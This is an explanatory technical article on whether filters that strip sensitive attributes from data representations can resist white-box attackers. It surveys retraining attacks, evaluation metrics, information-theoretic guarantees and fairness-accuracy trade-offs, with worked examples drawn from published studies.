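# Can a filter that removes sensitive attributes from representations withstand a white-box attacker?

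## What a representation filter does and what the attacker knows

A representation filter is a program that transforms personal data before release. It is meant to keep the data useful for one chosen task while making some sensitive attribute of the person, such as race, sex or identity, hard or impossible to infer. The filter may be the first layers of a neural network, a projection that deletes certain directions from a vector, a layer of random noise, or a converter that replaces one voice with another. Its output, called the representation, may be a vector, an image, text or sound.

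A face-recognition network turns a photograph into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that the operator stores and later compares with new ones. The embedding also encodes gender and ethnicity, although nobody trained the network to predict them. Anyone who obtains the stored embeddings, by theft or sharing, can therefore infer attributes that people never disclosed (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026, *TEMPER*). Filters are meant to prevent this, and encryption is an alternative. Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks*, compute directly on encrypted embeddings, which requires a lot of computation. A filter avoids that extra computation but leaves its output unencrypted.

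Whether a filter protects anyone depends on what a determined attacker can infer from its output. A white-box attacker is especially hard to defend against, because they have the architecture and weights (the learned numbers) of both the filter and the model that uses its output, and can train new models of their own. Their aim is to infer the hidden attribute. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier err, are a different kind of attack, but the rules researchers have developed for testing defences against them also apply to filters.

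### From a photograph to a prediction

In *A Hybrid Deep Learning Architecture for Privacy-Preserving Mobile Analytics*, Osia, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2017) described how to split one neural network between a phone and a server. The service provider trains the network, cuts it in two and sends the first part to the phone. The phone runs that part on a photograph and uploads the resulting features, then the server runs the remaining layers and returns an answer. Engineers call this split inference. The server receives features instead of the image. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) gives the example of a camera that sends features to a detection server.

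X is the photograph, f is the filter on the phone, and Z = f(X) is the representation that leaves the phone. The server's task classifier predicts the task label Y from Z, and S is the sensitive attribute. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) studied a version of this case with more than 23,000 face images from the UTKFace collection, in which the server is supposed to learn the person's gender (Y) and nothing about race (S). Some filters also use random numbers R, which the phone draws afresh for each release, so Z = f(X, R).

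A perfect filter would make Z statistically independent of S, so that Z had the same distribution for every race. A filter that always outputs zero achieves this, so the difficulty is keeping Z predictive of Y at the same time.

Cutting the network in two does not by itself remove sensitive attributes. Osia and colleagues expected the deeper layers to lose information irrelevant to the task, but they did not rely on this. They also added noise, reduced the number of dimensions, and used extra training to pull together the representations of faces with the same task label. Song and Shmatikov tested a cut without these additions. They trained a new model to predict race from the last layer before the output of a gender classifier, and it was correct for 62.2% of test images, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the most common race. When they trained the gender classifier on faces of a single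 race, the new model's accuracy hardly changed (60.8% to 62.0%, depending on the race). Because race gets into the representation even then, designers have to remove it deliberately, for instance by training the filter jointly against a simulated attacker, as in *Minimax Filter* (2016).

### How much the attacker holds

An attacker who sees only Z, for example in a leaked server log, has few options. If Z is still an image or a recording, they can run an ordinary classifier trained on unfiltered data. Such a classifier is a frozen attacker, meaning that it isn't retrained in response to the filter. If Z is a vector in unfamiliar coordinates, an existing classifier won't work, and the attacker needs labelled examples to train a new one.

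An attacker with query access can feed photographs they choose into the filter and read its output, without knowing anything about its internal workings.

The white-box attacker has the weights of the filter and the task classifier. They can run the filter offline as often as they like and calculate how each output number changes with each input pixel. This makes further attacks possible, such as reconstructing an approximate photograph from Z, which *PriPHiT* (2024) does by gradient descent. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reserves "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and would call an attacker with the weights but not the training data "gray-box". For a filter, defining white-box access as access to the weights alone is more useful, because the phone stores the weights.

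A white-box attacker may still not know the random draws R behind a particular release. For example, the attacker may know how much noise a phone adds to photographs but not which noise it added to this one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a critique of defences against adversarial examples, lists these two kinds of knowledge separately among the things a defender may reveal or withhold. *Deep Learning in the Field of Biometric Template Protection* (2023) describes a similar scale used by researchers who protect stored fingerprints and faces: a naïve attacker knows nothing of the scheme, a "general" attacker knows the algorithm, and a "full disclosure" attacker also knows the secrets.

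### Why a shipped filter counts as known

In the arrangement of Osia and colleagues, the user wants to hide race or identity from the service provider, but the provider trained the filter and therefore already knows it. Encrypting the model on the phone doesn't change that.

Outsiders also have a good chance of obtaining a model. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app markets and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the device. Of these, 41% left their models unencrypted. The team ran the apps that did encrypt their models and searched memory for the decrypted copies. They describe this method as unsophisticated, but it worked on 66% of those apps. Protection has improved since then, and developers now isolate models in software sandboxes or secure hardware. But Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026),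 in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of 71 studies, report that this isolation makes attacks harder but that numerous studies have found ways around it.

Regardless of how secure phones are, Kerckhoffs' principle also gives a reason to assume that the attacker knows the filter. Under this rule of cryptography from 1883, a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except a small key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply the principle to machine learning and give two conditions for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and an attacker with query access must not be able to extract it. A filter's weights do poorly on the first condition, since replacing them means training a new filter and sending it to every phone. Random numbers that the phone draws anew for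 each release meet both conditions. A single random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

### The retraining attack

Song and Shmatikov give the basic attack on a filter in four lines of pseudo-code. It requires auxiliary data, meaning photographs of people whose race the attacker already knows. These need not come from the same collection as the victim's photograph.

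1. Pass each auxiliary photograph x through the filter to obtain z = f(x).
2. Pair each z with the known attribute s of the person in the photograph.
3. Train a new classifier on the pairs (z, s).
4. Apply the new classifier to the victim's Z and read off its prediction of S.

The result is a retrained attacker, which, unlike a frozen one, has learned where the filter puts each group. The procedure works the same way whether or not the filter's outputs resemble the original data. If the filter is random, the attacker can also pass the same photograph through it many times to learn the spread of outputs. Martinsson, Listo Zec and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Representation Learning for Synthetic Replacement of Private Attributes*, allow their attacker an unlimited number of such queries.

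The four steps require only query access, not the weights, so if the attack defeats a filter, it can do so without anyone stealing the model. For this attack, having a copy of the model matters only because nobody can then count, slow down or refuse the attacker's queries.

*An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on two published face filters that needs only black-box access, a fairly small collection of labelled faces and no trained classifier. The attacker runs the labelled faces through the filter, finds the results that most resemble the victim's Z, and takes the gender of the closest matches. This works because similar embeddings tend to belong to people of the same gender, and a filter that still supports face recognition has to keep similar faces similar. The designers of one of the filters, PE-MIU, had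 reported that it reduced the accuracy of gender prediction on a standard set of photographs from 89.5% to 50.2%. The matching attack recovered gender with an accuracy of up to about 90%.

Researchers who test filters on faces usually assume that the attacker has no labelled representation of the victim. Race and gender stay the same across photographs of a person, so an attacker who had one could recognise the victim and look the attribute up. Öztürk and colleagues therefore test only on people outside the attacker's labelled set, and state that removing an attribute protects only those people.

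### A filter that fools only the frozen attacker

A small example shows why a designer's choice of test attacker matters. Martinsson and colleagues built an artificial dataset of points in the plane. Records with S = 0 follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centered at (−1, 1), and records with S = 1 follow one centered at (1, −1). Both distributions have variance 0.7 along each axis. Suppose the two groups are the same size.

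The best classifier assigns each point to the nearer centre, so its decision boundary is the line x₁ = x₂. Each centre is √2 ≈ 1.414 from that line. The standard deviation is √0.7 ≈ 0.837, so the distance is 1.414 / 0.837 ≈ 1.69 standard deviations. A Gaussian point falls on the same side of the line as its centre with probability 0.955, so the best classifier is right about 95.5% of the time.

Now suppose the filter mirrors every point through the origin, so that Z = −X and the S = 0 and S = 1 clouds swap places. This destroys no information, since anyone can undo it by changing the signs back. The frozen attacker's accuracy still falls by 91 points, to 4.5%, because it keeps using the old rule. The retrained attacker passes some labelled points through the filter, learns where the clouds now are, and is right 95.5% of the time, as before.

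The exact mirror is an idealisation, but training can push a filter towards it. Martinsson and colleagues trained a filter to make its adversary assign low probability to the true attribute, and the points formed clear clusters on the wrong side of the line.

If the phone instead tosses a fair coin for each release and mirrors the point only on heads, both groups produce the same equal mixture of the two clouds. Z is then independent of S, and no attacker can exceed 50% accuracy, however much they retrain. Knowing the weights doesn't help, because they contain the mirroring rule but not the result of each toss. An attacker who learns the result can undo the mirroring and return to 95.5%. If the phone tosses the coin only once, at installation, and keeps the result, an attacker can infer it from a handful of labelled queries to that phone, as with the fixed random vector of Carlini and colleagues.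 Random mirroring also prevents the honest server from performing any task that depends on which side of the origin a point lies on.

### Scoring an attack

Accuracy, the share of correct guesses, means little without the base rate, which is the accuracy an attacker would get by ignoring Z and always guessing the most common value. In CelebSet, a face collection that Kaushik and colleagues use, 79.85% of the images are labeled "white", so an attacker who always answers "white" is right about 80% of the time without using the representation. The attacker's advantage is the accuracy minus what the attacker could have achieved without Z, which in the simplest case is the base rate.

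Song and Shmatikov's attacker, given unfiltered representations, identified the person in a face photograph 33.7% of the time and the writer of a Yelp review 33.1% of the time. Subtracting the base rates of 1.4% and 15.9% turns these nearly equal accuracies into advantages of about 32 and 17 points.

Balanced accuracy is another way to account for unequal group sizes. It is the share of correct guesses within each group, averaged over the groups, so always guessing the same group scores 50% with two groups and 25% with four, whatever their sizes.

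The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies when the attacker produces a score rather than only a yes-or-no answer. It is the probability that a randomly chosen record with the attribute scores higher than a randomly chosen record without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The equal error rate (EER) comes from matching tasks, such as deciding whether two recordings have the same speaker. It is the error rate at the decision threshold where the false-match and missed-match rates are equal. An EER of 50% is chance, and a lower EER means a more successful attack.

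Here is how the point-in-the-plane example scores, treating S = 1 as the "match":

| Filter | Attacker | Accuracy | Advantage | AUROC | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Frozen | 95.5% | +45.5 points | 0.992 | 4.5% |
| Mirror | Frozen | 4.5% | −45.5 points | 0.008 | 95.5% |
| Mirror | Retrained | 95.5% | +45.5 points | 0.992 | 4.5% |
| Fresh coin toss | Retrained | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Fresh coin toss | Knows the toss | 95.5% | +45.5 points | 0.992 | 4.5% |

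For privacy, the score in the second row should be at chance. A score far below chance is as bad as one far above it, because the attacker can simply reverse every answer.

Even a score at chance proves less than it seems to, since all of these numbers describe one particular attacker. Öztürk and colleagues make the point with an inequality. Let H(S) be the uncertainty about the attribute before anyone looks at Z, let I(S; Z) be the mutual information, the amount by which a perfect reader of Z could reduce that uncertainty, and let L be the average logarithmic loss of some actual attacker on new data. Then

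I(S; Z) ≥ H(S) − L.

An attacker who does well (small L) proves that the representation carries the attribute, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the attribute is gone, because a better attacker may exist. Evaluators can therefore try several kinds of attacker and report the strongest result. Decodability here means how well the best tested attacker recovers S from Z. Öztürk and colleagues use four families of classifier and treat gender decodability as near chance up to a balanced accuracy of 52.5%, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be slightly too high.

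### What the attacker could have guessed anyway

An attacker without Z can most simply guess the attribute from its base rate, but can often do better with other information. Someone who knows a patient's age, neighbourhood and diagnosis can make a fair guess at ethnicity from public statistics. Statisticians have long used this approach, called imputation, to fill gaps in survey data. No filter can prevent such guesses, because they do not use its output, so they should not count as leakage. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) requires the test to measure the incremental signal that the representation exposes, not how predictable the attribute is in the population.

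*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) shows how misleading an attack's accuracy can be when it is reported without a baseline. The setting differs from the phone and the server in that the attacker knows most fields of a record, has access to a model whose training data included that record, and wants the missing field. The paper compares published attacks with an imputation model that doesn't use the target model, on census records (gender and race) and Texas hospital records (gender and ethnicity). For race in the census data, always guessing the most common value was right 78% of the time and imputation 82%, so the best attack's 83%, which would sound alarming by itself, was only one point better than imputation. Two attacks that ignored how common each value was were right 6% of the time. Across the four attributes, the best attack beat imputation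 by one to five percentage points, and it did so by including the imputation estimate in its own score.

The comparison depends on how much the attacker already knows. In another test by Jayaraman and Evans, each attack picked the 100 patients it rated most likely to be Hispanic, from a population that was about 28% Hispanic. With 5,000 records to learn from, 62% of the imputation model's picks were correct, compared with 60% for an attacker who could query the target model. With only 50 records, imputation fell to 24%, no better than picking at random, while the querying attacker reached 33% and an attacker with the model's weights reached 50%. Jayaraman and Evans consider this a real privacy risk, even when the model reveals information about the population rather than the individual patient.

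For a filter, the fair comparison therefore gives the same attacker the same auxiliary data twice, once with Z and once without. If V stands for everything the attacker knows about the victim apart from Z, the advantage is

P(best guess from Z and V is right) − P(best guess from V alone is right).

In the running case, V should include the task label Y, because the server is meant to learn Y, and a label that correlates with race reveals something about race by itself. In UTKFace, gender and race are only very weakly correlated (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.035). Knowing the gender therefore barely improves a guess at race, and nearly all of the 20-point difference between 42.5% and 62.2% must have come from the rest of the representation.

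## Proofs that a filter can hold against every attacker

Random mirroring defeated every retrained attacker because it gave both groups of points the same distribution. The same argument works for any filter whose output Z is statistically independent of S.

An attacker's guess is a function g(Z, W, U). W stands for the weights of the filter and the task classifier, and U for whatever else the attacker brings, such as auxiliary data about other people. The weights are the same for every user and existed before the victim took the photograph, so in this calculation they are constants. U has no connection with the victim either. For every z the attacker might see,

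P(S = s | Z = z, W, U) = P(S = s).

The best guess is then the most common value of S, and no choice of g beats the base rate. The weights do let the attacker work out exactly how Z is distributed in each group, but the distributions are identical, so a new classifier has nothing to learn from them. (The weights stop being harmless constants if the victim's own record was in the training data, which is the case Jayaraman and Evans studied.)

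Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, prove this for an attribute with two values. The gap, Δ, is the largest difference that any classifier can achieve between the rates at which it outputs 1 for the two groups. It runs from 0 to 1, and the best attacker's balanced accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory under which no computation on Z can yield more information about S than Z contains. If Z contains no information about S, neither does any guess made from Z, so Δ is zero.

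### Independence without losing the task

Random mirroring also ruined any task that depended on which side of the origin a point lay. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) gives an example in which the task can still be done. Records with S = 0 form two round clouds centred at (−3, 3) and (3, 3). Records with S = 1 form two clouds centred at (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The task label Y is 1 when a point's two coordinates have the same sign.

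The filter leaves every S = 0 point unchanged and mirrors every S = 1 point through the origin. The lower clouds land exactly on the upper ones, so Z has the same distribution for both groups and no attacker can guess S with more than 50% accuracy. The server can still predict Y almost perfectly by checking whether the first coordinate of Z is positive. The filter uses no random numbers, but it needs S as an input, so the phone would have to ask its owner for S or infer it.

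### What the attacker must not know about the person

These proofs assume that the attacker has no side information, i.e. facts about the victim from a source other than Z. Zhao and colleagues write this condition as I(Ŝ; S | Z) = 0, which means that the attacker's guess Ŝ is independent of the true attribute S given Z. The attacker can use auxiliary data about other people without violating the condition, but using a fact about the victim may violate it.

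In the mirrored-clouds example, Z alone reveals nothing about S, but an attacker can recover S every time by combining Z with a public record. Suppose the record shows that the first coordinate of the victim's original point was positive. This fact alone gives no information about S, because half of each group has a positive first coordinate. But if the first coordinate of Z is negative, the filter must have mirrored the point, so S = 1. If it is positive, S = 0.

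The weights matter in this attack because they contain the mirroring rule. To withstand an attacker who knows V about the victim, a filter must make Z independent of S given V, which independence of Z and S alone doesn't guarantee. A designer can seldom list everything that V might contain.

### When some information remains

Real filters rarely make Z exactly independent of S, so a useful theorem has to bound how well an attacker can do when a small leak remains. Zhao and colleagues derive such a bound from H\*, the uncertainty about S, in bits, that remains after seeing Z. A balanced two-valued attribute starts with 1 bit of uncertainty.

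Let e be the probability that the guess Ŝ is wrong, and let h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e), the uncertainty about whether it is wrong. The attacker works from Z alone, so the guess leaves at least as much uncertainty about S as Z does, which is H\*. On the other hand, anyone who knows the guess and also knows whether it is wrong can name S, because there are only two values. The uncertainty that remains after the guess is therefore at most h(e). Together,

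h(e) ≥ H\*.

This is the two-valued case of Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory. Since h has no simple inverse, Zhao and colleagues replace it with an easier expression and arrive at their theorem:

e ≥ H\* / (2 log₂(6/H\*)).

If H\* = 0.9 bits, a filter for a balanced attribute has let through a tenth of a bit. The theorem then guarantees an error of at least 0.9 / (2 × 2.737), or 16.4%, which leaves room for an attack that is right 83.6% of the time. Fano's inequality, one line earlier in the same proof, guarantees an error of at least 31.6%, so no attack can be right more than 68.4% of the time. At H\* = 1, the attacker can only guess at random and is wrong half the time, but the theorem guarantees an error of only 19.3%. A weak guarantee may therefore be due more to the algebra in the proof than to the filter.

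Even the tighter figure is an average over people. A filter that reveals S for one person in ten and nothing about the other nine also leaves 0.9 bits of uncertainty about S on average. The attacker then knows S with certainty for a tenth of the people, even though its overall error rate is 45%, well above 31.6%.

### InfoCensor and noise in the representation

Zheng and Li (2022), in *InfoCensor*, build a filter around a bound of this kind. For each photograph, their network outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution rather than one fixed vector, and the phone draws the released vector from that distribution. The draw happens during training and at every use. Some earlier methods added noise only during training. Zheng and Li argue that dropping the noise afterwards can bring the leak back, because a network without noise may pass on unlimited information about its input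 when the inputs are continuous.

Training minimises the task loss plus two penalties, one for the mutual information between Z and S and one for the mutual information between the server's prediction and S. The program cannot calculate the first penalty exactly, so it estimates it from each small batch of training records. For each attribute value, it averages the Gaussians of the records with that value into one mixture, then averages the Gaussians of the whole batch into another. The estimate measures how far each group's mixture lies from the overall one. That distance has no closed-form expression either, but the distance between two individual Gaussians does, so the program matches Gaussians from the two mixtures and searches for the matching with the lowest total distance.

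For a balanced two-valued attribute, with I the true mutual information between Z and S in bits, Zheng and Li prove that

P(guess is right) ≤ ½ (1 + √(1 − (1 − I)²)).

The table compares the three bounds by the highest attack accuracy each of them permits.

| Bound | Nothing leaked (I = 0) | A tenth of a bit leaked (I = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fano's inequality | 50% | 68.4% |
| Zheng and Li | 50% | 71.8% |
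| Zhao and colleagues | 80.7% | 83.6% |

Zheng and Li have a looser bound for attributes with many values. In one of their tests, the filter hides which of 22 people wrote a tweet. If all 22 were equally likely and Z carried no information, the bound would permit 22.4% accuracy, about five times the 4.5% from guessing.

They tested the filter against two attacks, the basic retraining attack and one that Song and Shmatikov call de-censoring. De-censoring adds a step in which the attacker trains a network to recognise the attribute in unfiltered data, then learns to translate filtered representations into that network's internal format before guessing. The attackers held half of each dataset as auxiliary data, and Zheng and Li tried eight training settings and kept the best result. The table gives the stronger of the two attacks in each case.

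| Data and hidden attribute | Attack, no defence | Attack, InfoCensor | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, gender | 82.6% | 61.4% | 54.1%, 54.5% |
| UTKFace, race | 68.4% | 49.2% | 54.1%, 54.1% |
| Tweets, author | 47.1% | 26.6% | 87.6%, 85.7% |
| Tweets, gender | 74.2% | 68.4% | 87.6%, 85.2% |
| Patient records, age group | 30.0% | 21.0% | 83.1%, 82.0% |

These reductions are large, with little loss in task performance, and exceed those Zheng and Li got from adversarially trained filters on the same data. But the filtered representations are still far from independent of the sensitive attributes. By Zhao and colleagues' counts for UTKFace, the base rates are 52.3% for gender and 42.5% for race, and the attackers still beat them by about nine and seven points, respectively. The tweet representations also leaked a good deal about gender.

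### Averaging repeated releases

The theorem behind InfoCensor covers only one draw of Z for each record. Each time the phone releases the same record with new noise, the protection weakens, because an attacker can average out the noise across releases.

Suppose a filter reduces a record to a single number, 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. If the groups are equally large, the best attacker guesses the second group whenever the number exceeds 0.5. This threshold lies 0.5/3 ≈ 0.167 standard deviations from each mean, so the attacker is right 56.6% of the time. If the phone sends the same record 36 times with fresh noise, the attacker averages the 36 numbers. The average has a standard deviation of 3/√36 = 0.5, which puts the threshold one standard deviation from each mean, so the attacker is right 84.1% of the time.

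| Releases of the same record | Standard deviation of the average | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 56.6% |
| 9 | 1 | 69.1% |
| 36 | 0.5 | 84.1% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 95.2% |

To keep 36 releases as safe as one, the phone would need to add six times as much noise to each. Alternatively, it could draw the noise once for each record, store the noisy result and send that same result every time. Unlike the single random vector that Carlini and colleagues warned about, this noise differs from record to record. However, an attacker could still combine the results from two photographs of the same face, because each is a separate record with its own noise, while the person's race is the same in both.

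PAC privacy (after "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory) handles repeated releases by keeping a budget. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) states that a cap on the mutual information between a secret and a release limits how much any inference attack can improve on what the attacker could have guessed beforehand. In *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026), a design for private databases, c noisy outputs with a budget of B each use a total of cB, and that total determines the limit on the attacker. In the example above, one release carries about 0.02 bits about the group, so 36 releases could carry at most 0.72 bits, and the actual figure is about 0.49.

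These systems mostly protect a different secret, such as which records went into a database or a training set. A filter would need to apply the same accounting to S, or to the person's whole record. Like the flow-based filters below, these systems also assume a distribution for the inputs. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) needs that assumption to set the noise, though it can do so for any function without analysing how the function works.

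### Calculating the best attacker with normalizing flows

A designer who knows how Z is distributed in each group does not need to train test attackers. The best possible attacker picks the group in which the observed z is more probable, and the designer can calculate how often that attacker succeeds. With an ordinary neural network, however, many inputs may lead to the same z, and nobody can add up all their probabilities.

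Balunović and colleagues avoid this with normalizing flows, which are neural networks that can run backwards because each output comes from exactly one input. Their filter has two flows, f₀ for people with S = 0 and f₁ for people with S = 1. They derive the bound in four steps.

1. Take a representation z and run both flows backwards, to find the one record in each group that would have produced it.
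2. Look up how probable each of those records is in its own group, and correct for how much the flow stretches or squeezes space at that point. This gives the probability density of z in each group.
3. Let the best attacker choose the group with the higher density.
4. Repeat for many sampled records and measure the gap Δ between the groups. No attacker's balanced accuracy can exceed (1 + Δ)/2, apart from a small sampling error that more samples reduce.

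Training pushes the two output distributions together while trying to keep the task classifier accurate, though its accuracy drops somewhat. On Adult, a set of American census records for predicting income, the calculated limit on an attacker's accuracy was 61.12%. A neural network that Balunović and colleagues trained as an attacker reached 59.56%, just below that limit.

The calculation in step 2 requires the distribution of the original records in each group, but in practice the designer has only an estimate. Balunović and colleagues prove that if each group's estimate assigns every event a probability within ε/2 of the true one, the true gap is at most the calculated gap plus ε. For example, estimates that are off by up to 0.05 would raise the Adult limit from 61.1% to 66.1%. But they say that the designer often can't compute ε, so the limit is proven only for the estimated population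 and has to be tested on the real one. The tests went well on tables with a modest number of columns, after the team had dropped some columns to make the estimate easier. Estimating the distribution of photographs, which have thousands of pixels, is far harder. Balunović and colleagues suggest that regulators could oversee the estimates, and acknowledge that the harm from poor ones is largely unexplored.

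Being able to run the filter backwards also helps an attacker with side information. A white-box attacker can carry out step 1 on the victim's z and get a candidate record for each of the two values of S. This works like the attack on the mirrored clouds, except that the map between the two candidates is more complicated. If the attacker knows the victim's age and only one candidate has that age, they learn S.

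### From a low training loss to a guarantee

Balunović and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial training on the mirrored clouds, where a perfect filter exists. Across 100 random starting points, it rarely found a filter that held the attacker to 50%. A designer therefore needs to check how close a trained filter's output is to being independent of the sensitive attribute, and the obvious check is misleading.

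When Zhao and colleagues apply their theorem to Adult and UTKFace, they can't compute H\*, so they substitute the loss of the best attacker their algorithm found. But an attacker's loss is never smaller than H\* and may be much larger. Putting a loss of 0.9 bits into the formula gives a "guaranteed" error of 16.4%, but no theorem supports that guarantee, because H\* could still be 0, in which case a better attacker would never be wrong. They report that the measured errors stayed above the guarantees for all the learned filters, but this is weak evidence, because any attacker whose predicted probabilities match the true frequencies will satisfy the inequality when its own loss is used.

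InfoCensor's estimate has a different weakness, a shortage of samples. A batch of 128 tweets by 22 authors has, on average, fewer than six tweets to represent each author in a 128-dimensional space. Zheng and Li acknowledge that this is too few and, for this test, add a small third penalty on the mutual information between the input and Z. Small errors in the estimate matter because attack accuracy rises steeply as soon as any information leaks. To guarantee by Fano's inequality that an attacker's accuracy stays below 51% on a balanced attribute, a designer would have to show that the leak is under about 0.0003 bits.

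*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) gets a guarantee from a finite sample by restricting the filter to a decision tree, which sorts people into a limited number of cells and releases only the cell. Any attacker can only choose a guess for each cell, so the designer only has to find out how mixed each cell is. The designer counts the groups in each cell among people whose data wasn't used to build the tree, and allows for sampling error. If a cell holds 50 people from each group, the true share of either could be anywhere from about 40% to 60% at 95% confidence. With 5,000 from each, the range is 49% to 51%. Adding up the worst cases gives a limit on Δ that holds with 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the population's distribution, as long as the sample was drawn from it at random.

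On a set of patient records, with age as the sensitive attribute, one such filter had a certified gap of at most 39.1%, which limits an attacker's balanced accuracy to 69.6%. The task classifier had a gap of 26.2%. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 more classifiers on the same representations, half of them to maximize the gap, and all stayed under the certified limit. Other certificates were much looser, such as a limit of 73% on the same data for a filter whose measured gap was at most 20%. The method suits tables better than photographs, because reducing a photograph to one of a few cells would discard most of the information the server needs.

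*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer certificate that lets the designer choose the maximum gap and a confidence level in advance. The method trains a filter on one part of the data and a separate attacker on the filter's output. It then runs the attacker on held-back records and calculates an upper confidence limit for the gap. If that limit exceeds the chosen maximum, the program returns "No Solution Found". It does not try again on the same held-back records, since repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck.

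Luo and colleagues trained their filters 20 times per setting on three datasets, with the confidence level at 90%, and the filters stayed within the chosen gap in at least 90% of runs. Several older methods, which estimate their bounds on the training data, satisfied the limit on validation data but often broke it on new test data. This is direct evidence that a low value in training doesn't establish independence. But the proof by Luo and colleagues assumes the best possible attacker, and they substitute an attacker they trained. The held-back records show only how well this trained attacker does on new people, so a stronger attacker could still exceed the limit.

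## Proofs that a useful filter must leak something

The filter for the mirrored clouds hid S completely and kept the task almost intact, because exactly half of each group had a positive label. Real groups usually differ in their labels, and researchers have proved two results, which people often confuse, about what a filter must then give up. The first is that hiding a single named attribute, such as race, lowers accuracy if that attribute correlates with the task label. The second is that, under a condition many tasks meet, no useful filter can achieve the far more ambitious goal of hiding everything except the task label.

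### The price of hiding one named attribute

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, use the share of positive labels in each group to derive how much accuracy a filter must lose to remove the sensitive attribute S. Suppose 20% of people with S = 0 and 50% of people with S = 1 have a positive label.

1. If Z is independent of S, so is every prediction the server makes from Z. The server therefore predicts "positive" for the same share q of both groups.
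2. If 50 people in 100 have a positive label and the server predicts only 20 positives, it has missed at least 30. In general, a group with a share p of positive labels has an error rate of at least |p − q|.
3. Adding the two groups' error rates, e₀ and e₁, gives e₀ + e₁ ≥ |0.2 − q| + |0.5 − q|, which is at least 0.3 whatever q is.

With p₀ and p₁ for the two shares, the bound is

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

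The choice of q determines how the 30 points of error are split between the groups. At q = 35%, each group has an error rate of at least 15%. At q = 20%, the S = 0 group may have no errors at all, while the S = 1 group has an error rate of at least 30%. If the S = 1 group makes up a tenth of the population, the overall error rate can then be as low as 3%, which looks harmless even though all the errors fall on the minority.

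A filter that knows both S and Y can get down to exactly 30 points. For everyone with S = 0, it passes on the true label. For S = 1, it passes on each positive label with a probability of 40% and otherwise outputs a negative. Both groups then show 20% positives, so the output is independent of S. *Extended Functional Representation Lemma* (2024) shows more generally that a filter that sees both the sensitive attribute and the useful data can hide the attribute perfectly and still release some information about the data, unless the attribute fully determines the data. The amount released may be small, and *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) points out that a solution can exist without being a useful representation.

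The minimum error depends on the pair of attributes. In UTKFace, by Zhao and colleagues' counts, one gender label applies to 45.7% of the white faces and 49.3% of the others. If a filter hides race, the error rates of the server's gender classifier on the two groups therefore only need to add up to at least 3.6 points. For age, labelled as up to 35 or over 35, the shares are 54.4% and 36.0%, so the minimum is 18.4 points. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) reports the same pattern for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Accuracy fell a lot for labels that correlated strongly with the private attributes but not for gesture labels.

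### Letting some of the attribute through

A filter that leaks a little can keep more accuracy. The server's prediction is one of the classifiers an attacker could run on Z, so its rate of positives can differ between the groups by at most Δ, the best attacker's gap. The bound of Zhao and Gordon becomes

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − Δ.

Zhao and colleagues prove a related trade-off between the attacker's advantage, which they define as Δ, and the same joint error:

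e₀ + e₁ ≥ ½ (d − √Δ)², provided that Δ ≤ d².

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two groups' label distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For rates of 20% and 50%, d is 0.270.

| Attacker's gap Δ | Attacker's balanced accuracy | Least joint error, Zhao and Gordon | Least joint error, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30 points | 3.7 points |
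| 0.01 | 50.5% | 29 points | 1.5 points |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 25 points | 0.1 points |
| 0.1 | 55% | 20 points | no bound |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 points | no bound |

The second bound is always weaker than the first, so the first is the better guide to how much a useful filter must leak. In the last row, the server predicts every label correctly. An attacker can then guess S = 1 for each positive label and S = 0 for each negative one, which is correct for 80% of one group and 50% of the other, or 65% on average.

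Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on the Adult census records, where 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earn at least $50,000, a difference of 19.7 points. They trained an income classifier with and without an adversary whose task is to infer gender from the classifier's last hidden layer.

| Weight on the adversary | Joint error | Gap between men and women in predicted high incomes |
|---|---|---|
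| None | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

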